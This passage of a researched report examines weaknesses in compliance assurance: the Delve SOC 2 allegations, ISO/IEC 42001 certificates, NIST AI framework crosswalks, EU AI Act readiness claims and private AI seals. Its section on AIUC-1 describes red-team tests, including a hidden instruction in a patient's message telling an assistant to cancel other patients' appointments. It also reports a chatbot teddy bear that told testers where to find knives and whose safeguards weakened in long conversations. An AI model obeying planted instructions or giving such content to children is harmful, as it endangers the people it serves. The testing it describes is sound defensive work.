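Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The removal is weak evidence about the audits, because DeepDelver had just published a separate accusation that Delve had copied another Y Combinator company's open-source code. Delve answered that the code's licence allowed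 this and that it had substantially rebuilt the software. Insight Partners briefly took down its article about investing in Delve.

A class action over "sham security audits", filed on 21 April in the federal court for Northern California, names Delve. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or state accountancy board appears to have made a public finding against Delve or its audit firms. Kocalar said in the spring that the company would carry on, according to an Economic Times report reposted by Infinity Compliance.

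### How a weak examiner stays hidden

If the allegations are true, a Delve client could have described its report in the correct terms and still misled its customers, because no examiner had done the testing. The report had a description, a list of controls, test results and a signed opinion, and nothing on the client's website would have revealed the problem.

The client and the auditor both had reasons not to look closely. The client wanted the report to win a contract, and the auditor earned its fee whether or not it found problems. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it could not answer them properly. Careful buyers could catch the problem, but each had to check separately.

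Confidentiality made the reports harder to check. A SOC 2 report is meant only for readers with a business reason to see it, and there is no public register of reports like NIST's list of validated modules. A buyer who saw one Delve report would have found a plausible document with the right company's name on it. The repetition became obvious only when DeepDelver could compare hundreds of reports. Clients' trust pages were public, though, and somebody could have compared them earlier. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* cites DeepDelver's claim that 321 of 322 pages showed identical sets of controls.

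Accountants had noticed the wider pattern before the scandal. In the Journal of Accountancy's February article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained, without naming Delve, about vendors whose reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

### Licensed accountants and accredited certifiers

The law is stricter about who may sign a SOC 2 report than about who may issue an ISO certificate. An unlicensed person who signs as a CPA breaks state law, while a certifier without accreditation can legally sell ISO 27001 certificates.

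Once an examiner is in business, however, accreditation probably provides closer supervision than peer review, since accreditors also watch a certifier's auditors at work. Accounting firms in the AICPA's programme have a peer review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The reviewers sample finished work from the firm's whole accounting and auditing practice, of which SOC 2 may be a small part. The AICPA now accepts that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A firm that has never enrolled escapes these reviews, although Pawlicki says that signing fraudulent reports without enrolling breaks state law.

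Under either system, buyers are protected only if they check. Inc. reports the allegation that Delve also sent clients to unaccredited overseas firms for certification. A buyer could have caught that by checking whether the certificate was accredited. For SOC 2, a buyer can look up the accounting firm's latest peer review in an AICPA database, as Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains, but cannot look up the SOC 2 report itself.

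IANS, a security research firm, advises buyers to check an auditor's "AICPA accreditation status", but the AICPA does not accredit auditors. The AICPA's ethics guidance, in Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, gives "AICPA-approved" as an example of a misstated credential. An accounting firm that called itself "AICPA-approved" would be using a near-miss label.

### Proposed repairs

The AICPA has responded mainly through peer review. In May 2026, without naming Delve, it told reviewers to watch for unrealistic timetables and heavy reliance on outside software. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may compare about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would mean that the work did not follow professional standards. The AICPA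 also planned to start contacting the leaders of reviews of SOC 2 firms on 1 June.

Comparing reports is the right test for this problem, since that is how DeepDelver found the repetition. But a firm could sign many reports in the three years between reviews, and one that does badly in a review usually only has to do corrective work, such as having an outsider check its engagements.

Under the AICPA's ethics guidance on auditors and software vendors, the auditor has to set the examination fee, so a package in which the vendor fixes the price may compromise the auditor's independence. Exclusive referrals and deadlines set by the vendor can do the same. The guidance also warns against promising a "100% pass rate". DeepDelver recalls Delve's assurance that it had never failed an audit, which comes close to such a promise. But the guidance binds accountants, and a software company that isn't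 an accounting firm can ignore it.

The AICPA is also rewriting the criteria. A draft published in October 2026 would merge overlapping points, make reports easier to read and add points on AI, such as data poisoning and model monitoring (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, and the new version would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. Another draft covers how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Better criteria would help conscientious auditors, but careless auditors could still copy the new answers into every report.

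The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that runs its own assurance programme, STAR. Its technology chief, Catteddu (2026), proposes in *Beyond Badge-Selling* to replace the annual bundle of documents with a public registry and evidence that software can check continuously. Companies would start with a self-assessment and could move up through automated checks and a human audit to continuous auditing. Catteddu was writing in January, after reports of possible certificate fraud but before DeepDelver's investigation, and blames part of the problem on annual audits that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Pawlicki takes nearly the opposite view of price, saying "you get what you pay for". Both have an interest in the answer, since the alliance sells an alternative and the AICPA represents the accountants who charge the fees.

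A public registry would make copied entries much easier to spot, and evidence taken from a company's systems is harder to invent than a pre-filled form. But software can check whether a laptop has disk encryption more easily than whether a board has discussed a risk. A scheme with several levels also makes new near-miss labels possible, because a company that has only assessed itself could advertise that it is "in the STAR registry".

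Buyers can do some of the checking themselves. IANS suggests asking who designed the tests, what the auditor received from the software vendor, and when. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) warns companies not to treat a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. A buyer who read even one of the leaked reports might have noticed the odd conclusion about insurance. But small buyers may not have anyone with the time or knowledge to do this, and many ask for an auditor's opinion because they cannot judge the controls themselves.

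## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and claims of alignment with NIST's AI framework

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company decides which of its AI systems to include, how much risk to accept and which controls it needs, and an outside auditor checks whether it manages those systems as the standard requires. This is similar to a SOC 2 examination, in which the company picks its own controls and an accountant tests them. Companies that have never had an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can still call themselves "aligned with" the standard, or with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has no official certificate.

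### What the certificate covers

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation manages the AI it develops, provides or uses. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for that system, but it does not limit how often a model may be wrong. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a draft European edition with the same text as the original, shows how many decisions fall to the company. The maker of Brindle, the invented assistant that drafts replies to patients, would have to:

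1. Set the scope, for example the development and operation of Brindle but not the company's separate tool for booking appointments.
2. Write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It might accept one draft in 500 with a mistake that a nurse has to correct.
3. Assess the risks to itself, to individuals and to society, such as a draft that leaves out a warning about a drug.
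4. Choose controls to reduce those risks, and compare them with the standard's own list, Annex A, to make sure that it has not missed a necessary one.
5. List the controls in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each one. It might exclude the control on acquiring data because it buys its model from another company.
6. Have its managers approve the plan and accept the risks that remain.

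An auditor can object if the company skips a step, ignores its own criteria or leaves out a control that its risks clearly require. But the auditor has no maximum error rate to apply, so the makers of two similar assistants could both hold certificates even if one accepted ten times as many mistakes as the other.

The standard sets no error limit because it is meant for organisations of any size and type, and no single limit would suit both a hospital assistant and a film recommender. The accreditation forum IAF (2025) calls the standard "intentionally general" and advises pairing it in riskier settings with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria, as forestry and food safety already do.

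The scope is therefore the first thing to read on a certificate. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) write in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that the scope names the AI systems and components covered, and the company's role as a developer, provider or user of them. Both work for Schellman, an American audit firm that issues these certificates. A company may leave its riskiest product out of the scope, and the certificate will still carry the company's name.

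### Stage 1, stage 2 and the yearly visits

The audit has two stages, according to Sigman's *ISO 42001* (2025). In the first, which usually takes one or two days, the auditor reads the company's policies and documents and judges whether the company is ready for the full audit. In the second, which usually takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches processes and collects evidence that the company applies its controls. The company has to correct any failures before it gets the certificate.

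A certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a shorter surveillance audit, which checks only a sample of the controls and concentrates on day-to-day operation, evaluation and improvement. The company then needs a full audit to renew.

AI products change quickly, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, unlike a FIPS 140 certificate, is not tied to an exact version. Brindle's maker could replace the model behind Brindle the week after an audit and keep its certificate, as long as it handled the change through the process the auditor had approved. That is convenient for a company that updates its software every month, but a hospital may be using a model that no auditor has seen evidence about.

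Auditors may not see everything even during a visit. Before the audit, the client must say whether it is withholding confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and the certifier then decides whether it can do the audit without it. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This rule comes from ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that ISO (2025) and the IEC published that July.

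### Nineteen months without AI rules for certifiers

Certifiers were selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates long before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Most of the dates below come from Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). Tesseract sells checks on companies' AI assurance claims, so it has an interest in finding weak claims, but it took the dates from published announcements.

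| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | AI Clearing, a construction software company, announces a certificate against the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| December 2023 | ISO and the IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| January 2024 | The US accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), opens a programme for certifiers |
| 24 September 2024 | ANAB accredits its first certifier, Schellman |
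| December 2024 | The Dutch accreditor, RvA, accredits the British Standards Institution (BSI) |
| 7 July 2025 | ISO and the IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI announces accreditation by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) |
| 10 March 2026 | BSI announces accreditation by ANAB |

During those nineteen months, accreditors were already assessing certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems, so Tesseract goes too far in writing that the certificates had "no scheme behind them". Those rules cover matters such as impartiality but not what an auditor should know about AI. To fill that gap, Canada's accreditor used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certifier, which then began moving to the published text, according to the IAF report. Tesseract accepts that the early certificates were not worthless, but they deserve more questions,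 especially any issued before September 2024, when ANAB had not yet accredited anyone.

The newer rules require auditors to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and at least 24 hours of training. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, and ISO specifically forbids certifiers from avoiding this rule by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment".

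The leader of an audit team should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can count instead. A certificate issued in 2026 may therefore rest on an audit led by someone new to auditing AI management.

Buyers can now choose among several accredited certifiers. Besides Schellman and BSI, ANAB has accredited DEKRA, according to DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*, and DQS, according to DQS. SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* lists accreditation from ANAB and from Singapore. In Britain, LRQA has announced accreditation by UKAS, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now both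 include ISO/IEC 42006 among the standards each body uses.

Some firms advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification before they are accredited for it. Linford & Company discloses that it is "not currently accredited" for this standard, but the notice appears below a form for requesting a certification assessment. The page's title, *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, suggests that the firm already sells accredited certificates.

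Checking an accreditation can take some work. In August 2026 Tesseract searched the public UKAS register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI had announced its accreditation. UKAS has since directed buyers to a web page where they can browse accredited bodies by category. Buyers cannot list all of one certifier's certificates on CertSearch, so a company's absence from the search results does little to show that it is uncertified.

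Tesseract suggests asking a supplier for the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and the statement of applicability or at least a list of the excluded controls. The last may be the hardest to get, because companies do not have to publish it. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certificate to state which version of the statement it is based on, so a buyer can ask for the right one. Anyone who suspects a false claim should first complain to the certifier. ISO offers to help if that fails but does not guarantee a result.

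### Aligning with a framework that has no certificate

NIST published its AI framework in January 2023. Its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) contain 72 subcategories, each a short description of something an organisation should achieve.

Many of these descriptions depend on the company's own judgement. Under Measure 2.6, for example, the company should demonstrate that its AI system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its "risk tolerance", which the company itself determines under Map 1.5. Brindle's maker could set a high tolerance, run a few tests and correctly report that Brindle had stayed within it.

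"Aligned" is the strongest claim a careful company can make about NIST's AI framework, but companies can also make it carelessly. A critic would need the company's internal files to refute the claim, and even those might not be enough, because NIST has not set a minimum number of subcategories that a company must meet to call itself aligned.

A specific claim avoids the problem. If Brindle's maker wrote that in March it had tested Brindle's drafts for gender bias and published the results, a hospital could check the claim without anyone defining "aligned".

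### How crosswalks lead from one name to the next

A crosswalk is a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. A company that has done the work for one framework can use a crosswalk to see which parts of the second it has probably covered. This saves time and avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also makes it easy for the company to name the second framework in its marketing.

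Sellers of compliance services encourage companies to use the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together. RSI Security's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework to ISO-IEC-42001 Crosswalk* recommends starting with the NIST framework and says this makes "aligning with" ISO/IEC 42001, and later certification, much easier. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes the two as interoperable. The security company Data443 offers its own crosswalk as a spreadsheet that compliance teams can add to their evidence packages and documents for prospective customers. Private AI certifiers also draw on these frameworks for their badges.

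The crosswalk on NIST's website is the best-known of these tables. Tesseract reports that it has 281 entries, of which 202 point to Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 and 79 to the numbered clauses. None points to Annex A, which contains the 38 controls that a company has to accept or exclude in its statement of applicability. Annex B only gives guidance on implementing those controls.

Counting the entries in NIST's crosswalk confirms these totals, although one of the 281 is a duplicate, because the same guidance appears twice under Manage 1.1. Tesseract is also right that the crosswalk refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The timing explains this, since INCITS/NIST (2023) scheduled a workshop on the crosswalk for 28 September 2023, about three months before the standard came out.

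The missing controls matter less than Tesseract's title suggests, because the two annexes use matching numbers. For example, A.3.2 is the control on defining roles and responsibilities, and B.3.2 is the guidance on it. As Tesseract acknowledges, a reader can usually find the matching entry by changing the letter.

But errors in the crosswalk make this shortcut risky. Under Govern 3.2, it lists B.3.2 with the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to clause 9.3.2 of the main text. Under Map 1.4, it gives B.2.2 the title "Customers", but B.2.2 is the guidance on AI policy, and B.10.4 covers customers. A program that replaced B with A would send a company to controls on roles and policy, when the intended references were probably to management reviews and customers.

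NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names Microsoft as the provider of the table and describes the crosswalks on the page as submissions from users of the framework. NIST's staff check that a submission reflects the framework accurately, but NIST states that listing a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the document being compared with the framework, or that either document covers everything in the other. Tesseract calls the table a US government work in the public domain, which is open to doubt if Microsoft provided it.

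A larger problem is that a crosswalk matches requirements by topic, and requirements on the same topic may differ. Measure 2.11 in the NIST framework calls for a company to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The crosswalk matches it to guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. A company could write a thoughtful impact assessment that mentions bias as a risk without measuring it, and the crosswalk would still match the guidance to Measure 2.11.

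Small steps like this can add up. Suppose Brindle's maker follows ten of NIST's subcategories and calls itself aligned with the framework. It then uses a crosswalk to add "and ISO/IEC 42001". In *ISO/IEC 42001*, the American standards institute ANSI writes that the standard "aligns with" government initiatives such as the EU AI Act, so the company adds the Act as well. The brochure now lists three respected names, though the company has done no new work since its first claim.

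### Four company announcements

Companies that hold certificates can also give the wrong impression, usually in the headlines of their announcements. On 1 September, CMiC, which sells software for running construction companies, announced that it had earned ISO/IEC 42001 certification, "Reinforcing the Value and Rigor Behind its AI-Powered NEXUS Platform" (CMiC, 2026). The certificate covers AL, a chatbot for analytics and reports within NEXUS. Its stated scope does not mention the platform's AI agents, which match purchase orders, reconcile accounts and assign costs.

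CMiC states the scope in its first paragraph and names Schellman as the accredited certifier, so a careful reader can work out what the auditors covered, though a hurried one may conclude that they examined the agents handling the company's money. CMiC also twice calls AL its "certified AI chatbot", although Schellman certified only the management system that governs AL. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and that phrase looks very much like a product label.

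In November 2023, AI Clearing, whose software tracks progress on building sites, announced that it was the first technology company in the world with an "FDIS ISO 42001 certificate" from SGS. The wording was accurate, since FDIS stands for Final Draft International Standard, but few builders would know the abbreviation. Its chief executive added that the certificate proved that AI Clearing was the strongest AI company in the construction industry. A management system certificate cannot show that, because the auditors do not compare the company with its competitors. He also said that the company's AI models were "trustworthy, thoroughly validated, and verified before release". An auditor might have checked that AI Clearing had a procedure for validating models, but that would not show that the models were accurate.

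Sigman complains that an unnamed company caused confusion by claiming certification before the standard was final. He works for a competitor of SGS, but the objection is fair, because a company that passes an audit against a draft has met requirements that could still change.

Certifiers write some of the imprecise headlines themselves. In May 2026 BSI announced a certificate for Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector, under the headline *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (BSI, 2026). "AI certification" could easily make a reader think that BSI had tested the AI. The announcement's first sentence gives the standard's full name, including the words "Management System", but a reader who sees only the headline on a search page or in a newsletter would miss it.

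Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its certificate more carefully. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says that an independent third party has validated that the company is taking "proactive steps" to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. This modest description roughly matches what the auditors did, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim that Amazon's models are safe. Customers still have to check which of Amazon's AI services the certificate covers.

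### Why a certificate does not show compliance with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that help decide whom to hire. Following a harmonised standard can help a provider show that it complies. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested from a body such as CEN and recognised by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

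ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status. In July 2026 CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, published the first European standard designed for the Act, covering how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. When CEPA described it, the Commission had not yet recognised it, so even that standard did not give companies the presumption.

CEN is also preparing a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The draft went out for comment in November 2025, and CEN lists January 2028 as the publication date. The new edition could easily create another near-miss label. It will bring the legal benefit only if the Commission recognises it as a harmonised standard for the Act, but its name will probably begin with "EN", for European standard, and buyers may assume that this is enough.

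The standard and the Act also require different things. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company chooses which of its systems to include and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, and sets requirements for each high-risk system on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy to protect people's health, safety and rights. A bank could hold a certificate for its customer-service chatbot while the system that scores its loan applicants violated the Act.

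A certificate can still help a company prepare for the Act. The standard expects companies to take account of the laws that apply to them, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to know the legal obligations on AI. A company that already assesses risks and keeps records has less to do when the Act's duties begin. Sigman sells the certificates but states that having one does not automatically guarantee compliance with any other regulation. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards.

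Other lawmakers can give the same standard more legal weight. Manimbo and Sigman wrote in February 2026 that Colorado's AI law recognised adherence to ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible safe harbour, which would reduce a company's legal risk. Adherence is a looser condition than certification, but a company that relied on it in court would have to produce evidence. The same company can write "aligned with" in a brochure without being asked for any.

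### What "AI Act ready" can mean before the duties begin

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including the rules for general-purpose models, whose developers can sign a code of practice.

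A vendor that calls its high-risk product "AI Act ready" in December 2026 is making a claim about duties that do not yet apply. FedRAMP's old "Ready" label had an official definition, but no one has defined "AI Act ready". The phrase might mean that the vendor has checked every requirement, fixed the gaps and prepared its documents, or only that its lawyers have read the law and discussed it.

The delay makes the claim harder to test. Until the duties apply, authorities cannot find the vendor in breach of them, and customers have no official assessment to compare the claim with. The vendor may also sincerely believe it is ready and be wrong, because the Commission may not recognise the standards in their current form.

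It would be more useful for Brindle's maker to tell a hospital whether it thinks Brindle counts as high-risk, and why. Software that only drafts messages for a nurse to check may fall outside the category, while software that recommends treatment may count as a medical device. If Brindle is high-risk, the maker could state which date applies, which requirements it already has evidence for and which it has not started on. A hospital could put those statements into a contract and ask for the evidence when the date arrives.

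## Private AI seals and pledge badges

Anyone can call a product "AI Act ready", but creating a badge takes slightly more work because its owner has to write criteria and decide who may display it. Several private organisations have created AI badges over the past two years, and most of them mention ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework when explaining what their badge stands for.

AIQA Global, a Chicago ratings firm, scores how well companies govern their AI, and in November 2026 it launched a seal for products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which can take actions such as approving a refund without asking a person first. The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a non-profit that audits publishers, awards an "Ethical AI" certification. CSOAI offers a certificate that it ranks above both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST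 framework.

| Badge | Who wrote the criteria | Who checks | Who pays | Better-known names it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQA's score | AIQA's co-founder | AIQA | The company it rates | NIST's AI framework, EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with security executives from large companies | AIUC runs the tests; an audit firm that AIUC has authorised reviews the evidence | The agent's maker | NIST's AI framework, EU AI Act, MITRE ATLAS |
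| AAM's Ethical AI Certification | AAM | AAM | Publishers, through their membership | IAB, ISO, NIST |
| CSOAI's certificate | CSOAI | A certifier that CSOAI accredits | The applicant | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework |

None of the four appears to have named a company it turned down. AAM's policy is to identify only companies that pass.

### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman and including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). Its launch statement, in Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025), describes AIUC-1 as building on NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and adding requirements that an auditor can check.

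The claim to go further has some substance, because the assessment includes attacks on the product itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not require. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff compare the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and help it close the gaps. They then try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. If Brindle could book appointments as well as draft replies, for example, a tester might hide an instruction in one patient's message telling it to cancel every other patient's appointment. Finally, an outside firm such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

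The weakness is that AIUC fills so many roles. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. To its credit, Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. But AIUC sets and runs the tests after helping the client prepare for them, and ISO/IEC 42006 bars ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers from doing both.

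Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, so they have a reason to be strict. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give, but it has limits. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC is reportedly not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a partner that pays the claims, and earns a commission that may depend partly on the size of the losses. The incentive also disappears if a certified company never buys a policy.

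AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its agents to submit. The vendor also picks the auditor. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling agents that fail a retest.

Some companies with the certificate describe it less carefully. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced in May that it had met "the world's reference standard" for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, though the standard was only about ten months old. It added that the certification "validates" that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. Testers can establish that an agent resisted the attacks they tried, but "operate safely" also covers situations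 they did not test.

Audit firms have adopted the vocabulary of older schemes. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the firm as "provisionally accredited" to perform the audits. AIUC itself grants the accreditation, rather than an independent body such as UKAS, so a reader used to ISO/IEC 42001 would give the phrase too much weight. Mindgard offers a browser-based, six-question "AIUC-1 Readiness Self-Assessment". It calls this an informal check and not a certification, but a company that scored six out of six might still put "AIUC-1 ready" on its website.

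### From a company score to a product seal

AIQA Global (2026) began with a score, announcing in April that it would rate companies from 0 to 200 on 250 data points, using a method "grounded in" NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. According to *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026), the average score is 100, as in an IQ test, and the data points fall into five groups of 50, on subjects such as oversight, technical robustness and staff education. Chase Malackowski, AIQA's managing director and a graduate student in AI management, developed the method. His father James, the chairman, had previously built a system for rating patents.

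"Grounded in" indicates where the ideas came from, but not how many of the requirements were kept. AIQA's headline claims are less cautious than its small print, which states that scores "do not constitute regulatory compliance". A single number also doesn't show where the points came from. Shashoua reports that a company can raise its score by educating its staff, so if AIQA simply adds the five groups together, good training could make up for weak technical controls.

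AIQA launched its "AIQA Certified Product Seal" on 5 November 2026 under the headline *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run*. How a company runs its AI is a matter of governance, which is what the score measures, but "certified product" suggests that somebody tested the product. AIQA says companies can take part in its governance assessments without revealing model details or training data. A buyer who sees the seal has reason to ask whether AIQA examined the product or only the company's management of it.

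AIQA has also published the "Chicago Principles", which require assurance to be independent, measurable, auditable, comparable, continuously updated and accountable. James Malackowski wants buyers to judge any assurance provider by them. AIQA itself only partly meets the independence requirement. The companies it rates are its clients, an agreement lets it refer those with security weaknesses to a partner, SecureSky, and it is developing a stock index based on governance quality. Chase Malackowski says AIQA's rating criteria are open and that anyone repeating a rating with the same model should get the same result. If that proves true, outsiders could check AIQA's ratings far more easily than they can check a SOC 2 report.

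### "Ethical AI" in the media

To earn AAM's seal, a publisher completes a checklist on eight subjects and submits supporting documents. AAM lists any gaps, advises on fixing them and allows reasonable time to do so. It reviews certified companies every year and puts them on a public Assurance List, so readers can check whether a seal is genuine. AAM's *Alliance for Audited Media Expands Ethical AI Certification as a Member Benefit* (2026) announced in April that the programme, "developed by the industry for the industry", was now part of every publisher's membership. In October, ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* brought the idea to Britain, aiming to give consumers, regulators and advertisers more confidence.

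AAM states that its framework "aligns with" guidelines from AAM itself, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), ISO, NIST "and more". It does not specify which of ISO's many standards it means. The NIST claim is easier to check, but it has limited support. AAM's risk management control is titled "Govern, Map, Measure, Manage", after the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but its four requirements closely follow only four of that framework's 72 subcategories, all under Govern. Other parts of AAM's checklist touch on the remaining functions, for instance on bias, though the bias control applies only to publishers that train or modify their own models. The IAB claim is better supported, because AAM ties its disclosure rules to a named document, the IAB's framework of January 2026.

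Readers may also expect more from the word "ethical" than the rules require. AAM wants a visible label on any realistic image generated from a prompt, even if a person edited it afterwards. The rule for text is much narrower, covering only copy that comes entirely from AI prompts "with limited human refinement or editorial oversight". A certified news site could therefore leave the label off an article that a chatbot drafted and an editor reworked, as long as the site disclosed somewhere that it used AI. Many editors would defend that rule, but readers could not infer it from the seal.

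### A certificate that sits above the others

CSOAI's *ISO 42001 and NIST AI RMF* describes a certificate "designed to sit above individual standards". To get it, an organisation must show that its management system is "aligned with ISO 42001", that its risk methods are "consistent with NIST AI RMF" and that it follows CSOAI's own 52-article charter. An organisation could meet the first condition without holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so CSOAI's certificate can rest on a weaker claim than certification to the standard it is supposed to sit above.

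CSOAI says its certificate does not replace the other two documents. Its process includes a third-party audit, but CSOAI accredits the certifiers itself, and its advisory team offers help with anything from drafting policies to managing the whole programme. The scorecard may be the most useful part of the package because it maps an organisation's conformance to individual ISO clauses and NIST functions. A buyer could use it to see what "aligned" meant in that case, which the badge alone would not show.

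### Pledges, half-steps and the case for them

The Cloud Security Alliance, whose STAR programme covers cloud providers, has three tiers for AI. The lowest is a pledge, introduced in 2025, to follow four broad principles, including transparency and privacy. The next two are the levels of STAR for AI: the first is a self-assessment, and the second brings in outside auditors. A company at any tier can mention the alliance in its marketing, so buyers need to know which one it has reached.

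IEEE, the engineers' association, also has a step short of certification, in which people who have completed its training can assess an AI product and enter it in a registry. IEEE describes these assessments as a bridge between an unaudited product and a certified one, which is fair to buyers as long as that description appears with the logo.

Issuers have a reasonable case for such steps. The *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (2024), from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, found limited demand for AI certification, little investment in it and doubts about whether the standards were ready, so a small company can hardly buy a mature certificate. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes self-assessment and independent evaluation as both important and expects that self-assessment will often come first.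 Zeltser thinks that new certifications begin as claims and earn credibility as buyers and auditors examine them. Manimbo and Sigman, in their article for the Cloud Security Alliance, add a commercial reason, writing that companies that present AI governance as a sign of trust win customers faster.

The argument is stronger for cheap badges than for expensive ones. AAM's seal comes with membership, whereas AIUC-1 has no list price, and Mindgard considers it realistic mainly for large businesses. The argument also depends on issuers continuing to check badge holders. TrustArc now promotes its long-established TRUSTe seal as a sign of commitment to AI governance and cites more than 10,000 certifications. In 2014 the company, then called TRUSTe, settled FTC allegations that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of seal holders between 2006 and 2013. The websites kept displaying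 the seal, and visitors could not tell which ones TRUSTe had reviewed recently.

### Toys that talk

Parents are in a worse position than corporate buyers, who can at least ask for a report. The kidSAFE programme, a private American scheme, has offered a general safety seal and a separate "kidSAFE+" seal for compliance with the US children's privacy law. The FTC approved the programme for privacy compliance in 2014. A talking toy could qualify for the privacy seal by handling recordings of children lawfully, so parents could not judge from the seal what the toy might say.

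What a toy says can be the bigger problem. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics in detail. PIRG also found that the toys' safeguards tended to weaken in longer conversations, so an assessor who asked only a few questions could easily miss the fault.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Labelling System* proposes a different kind of label for children's AI products, similar to a nutrition panel. It would briefly explain, on the packaging and through a QR code, how the AI works and what options users have. The label wouldn't imply that anyone has approved the toy, so it would avoid one kind of false assurance. But the maker would fill it in, and few makers would disclose that a toy bear's safeguards weaken after half an hour of use.

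### What people infer from a label

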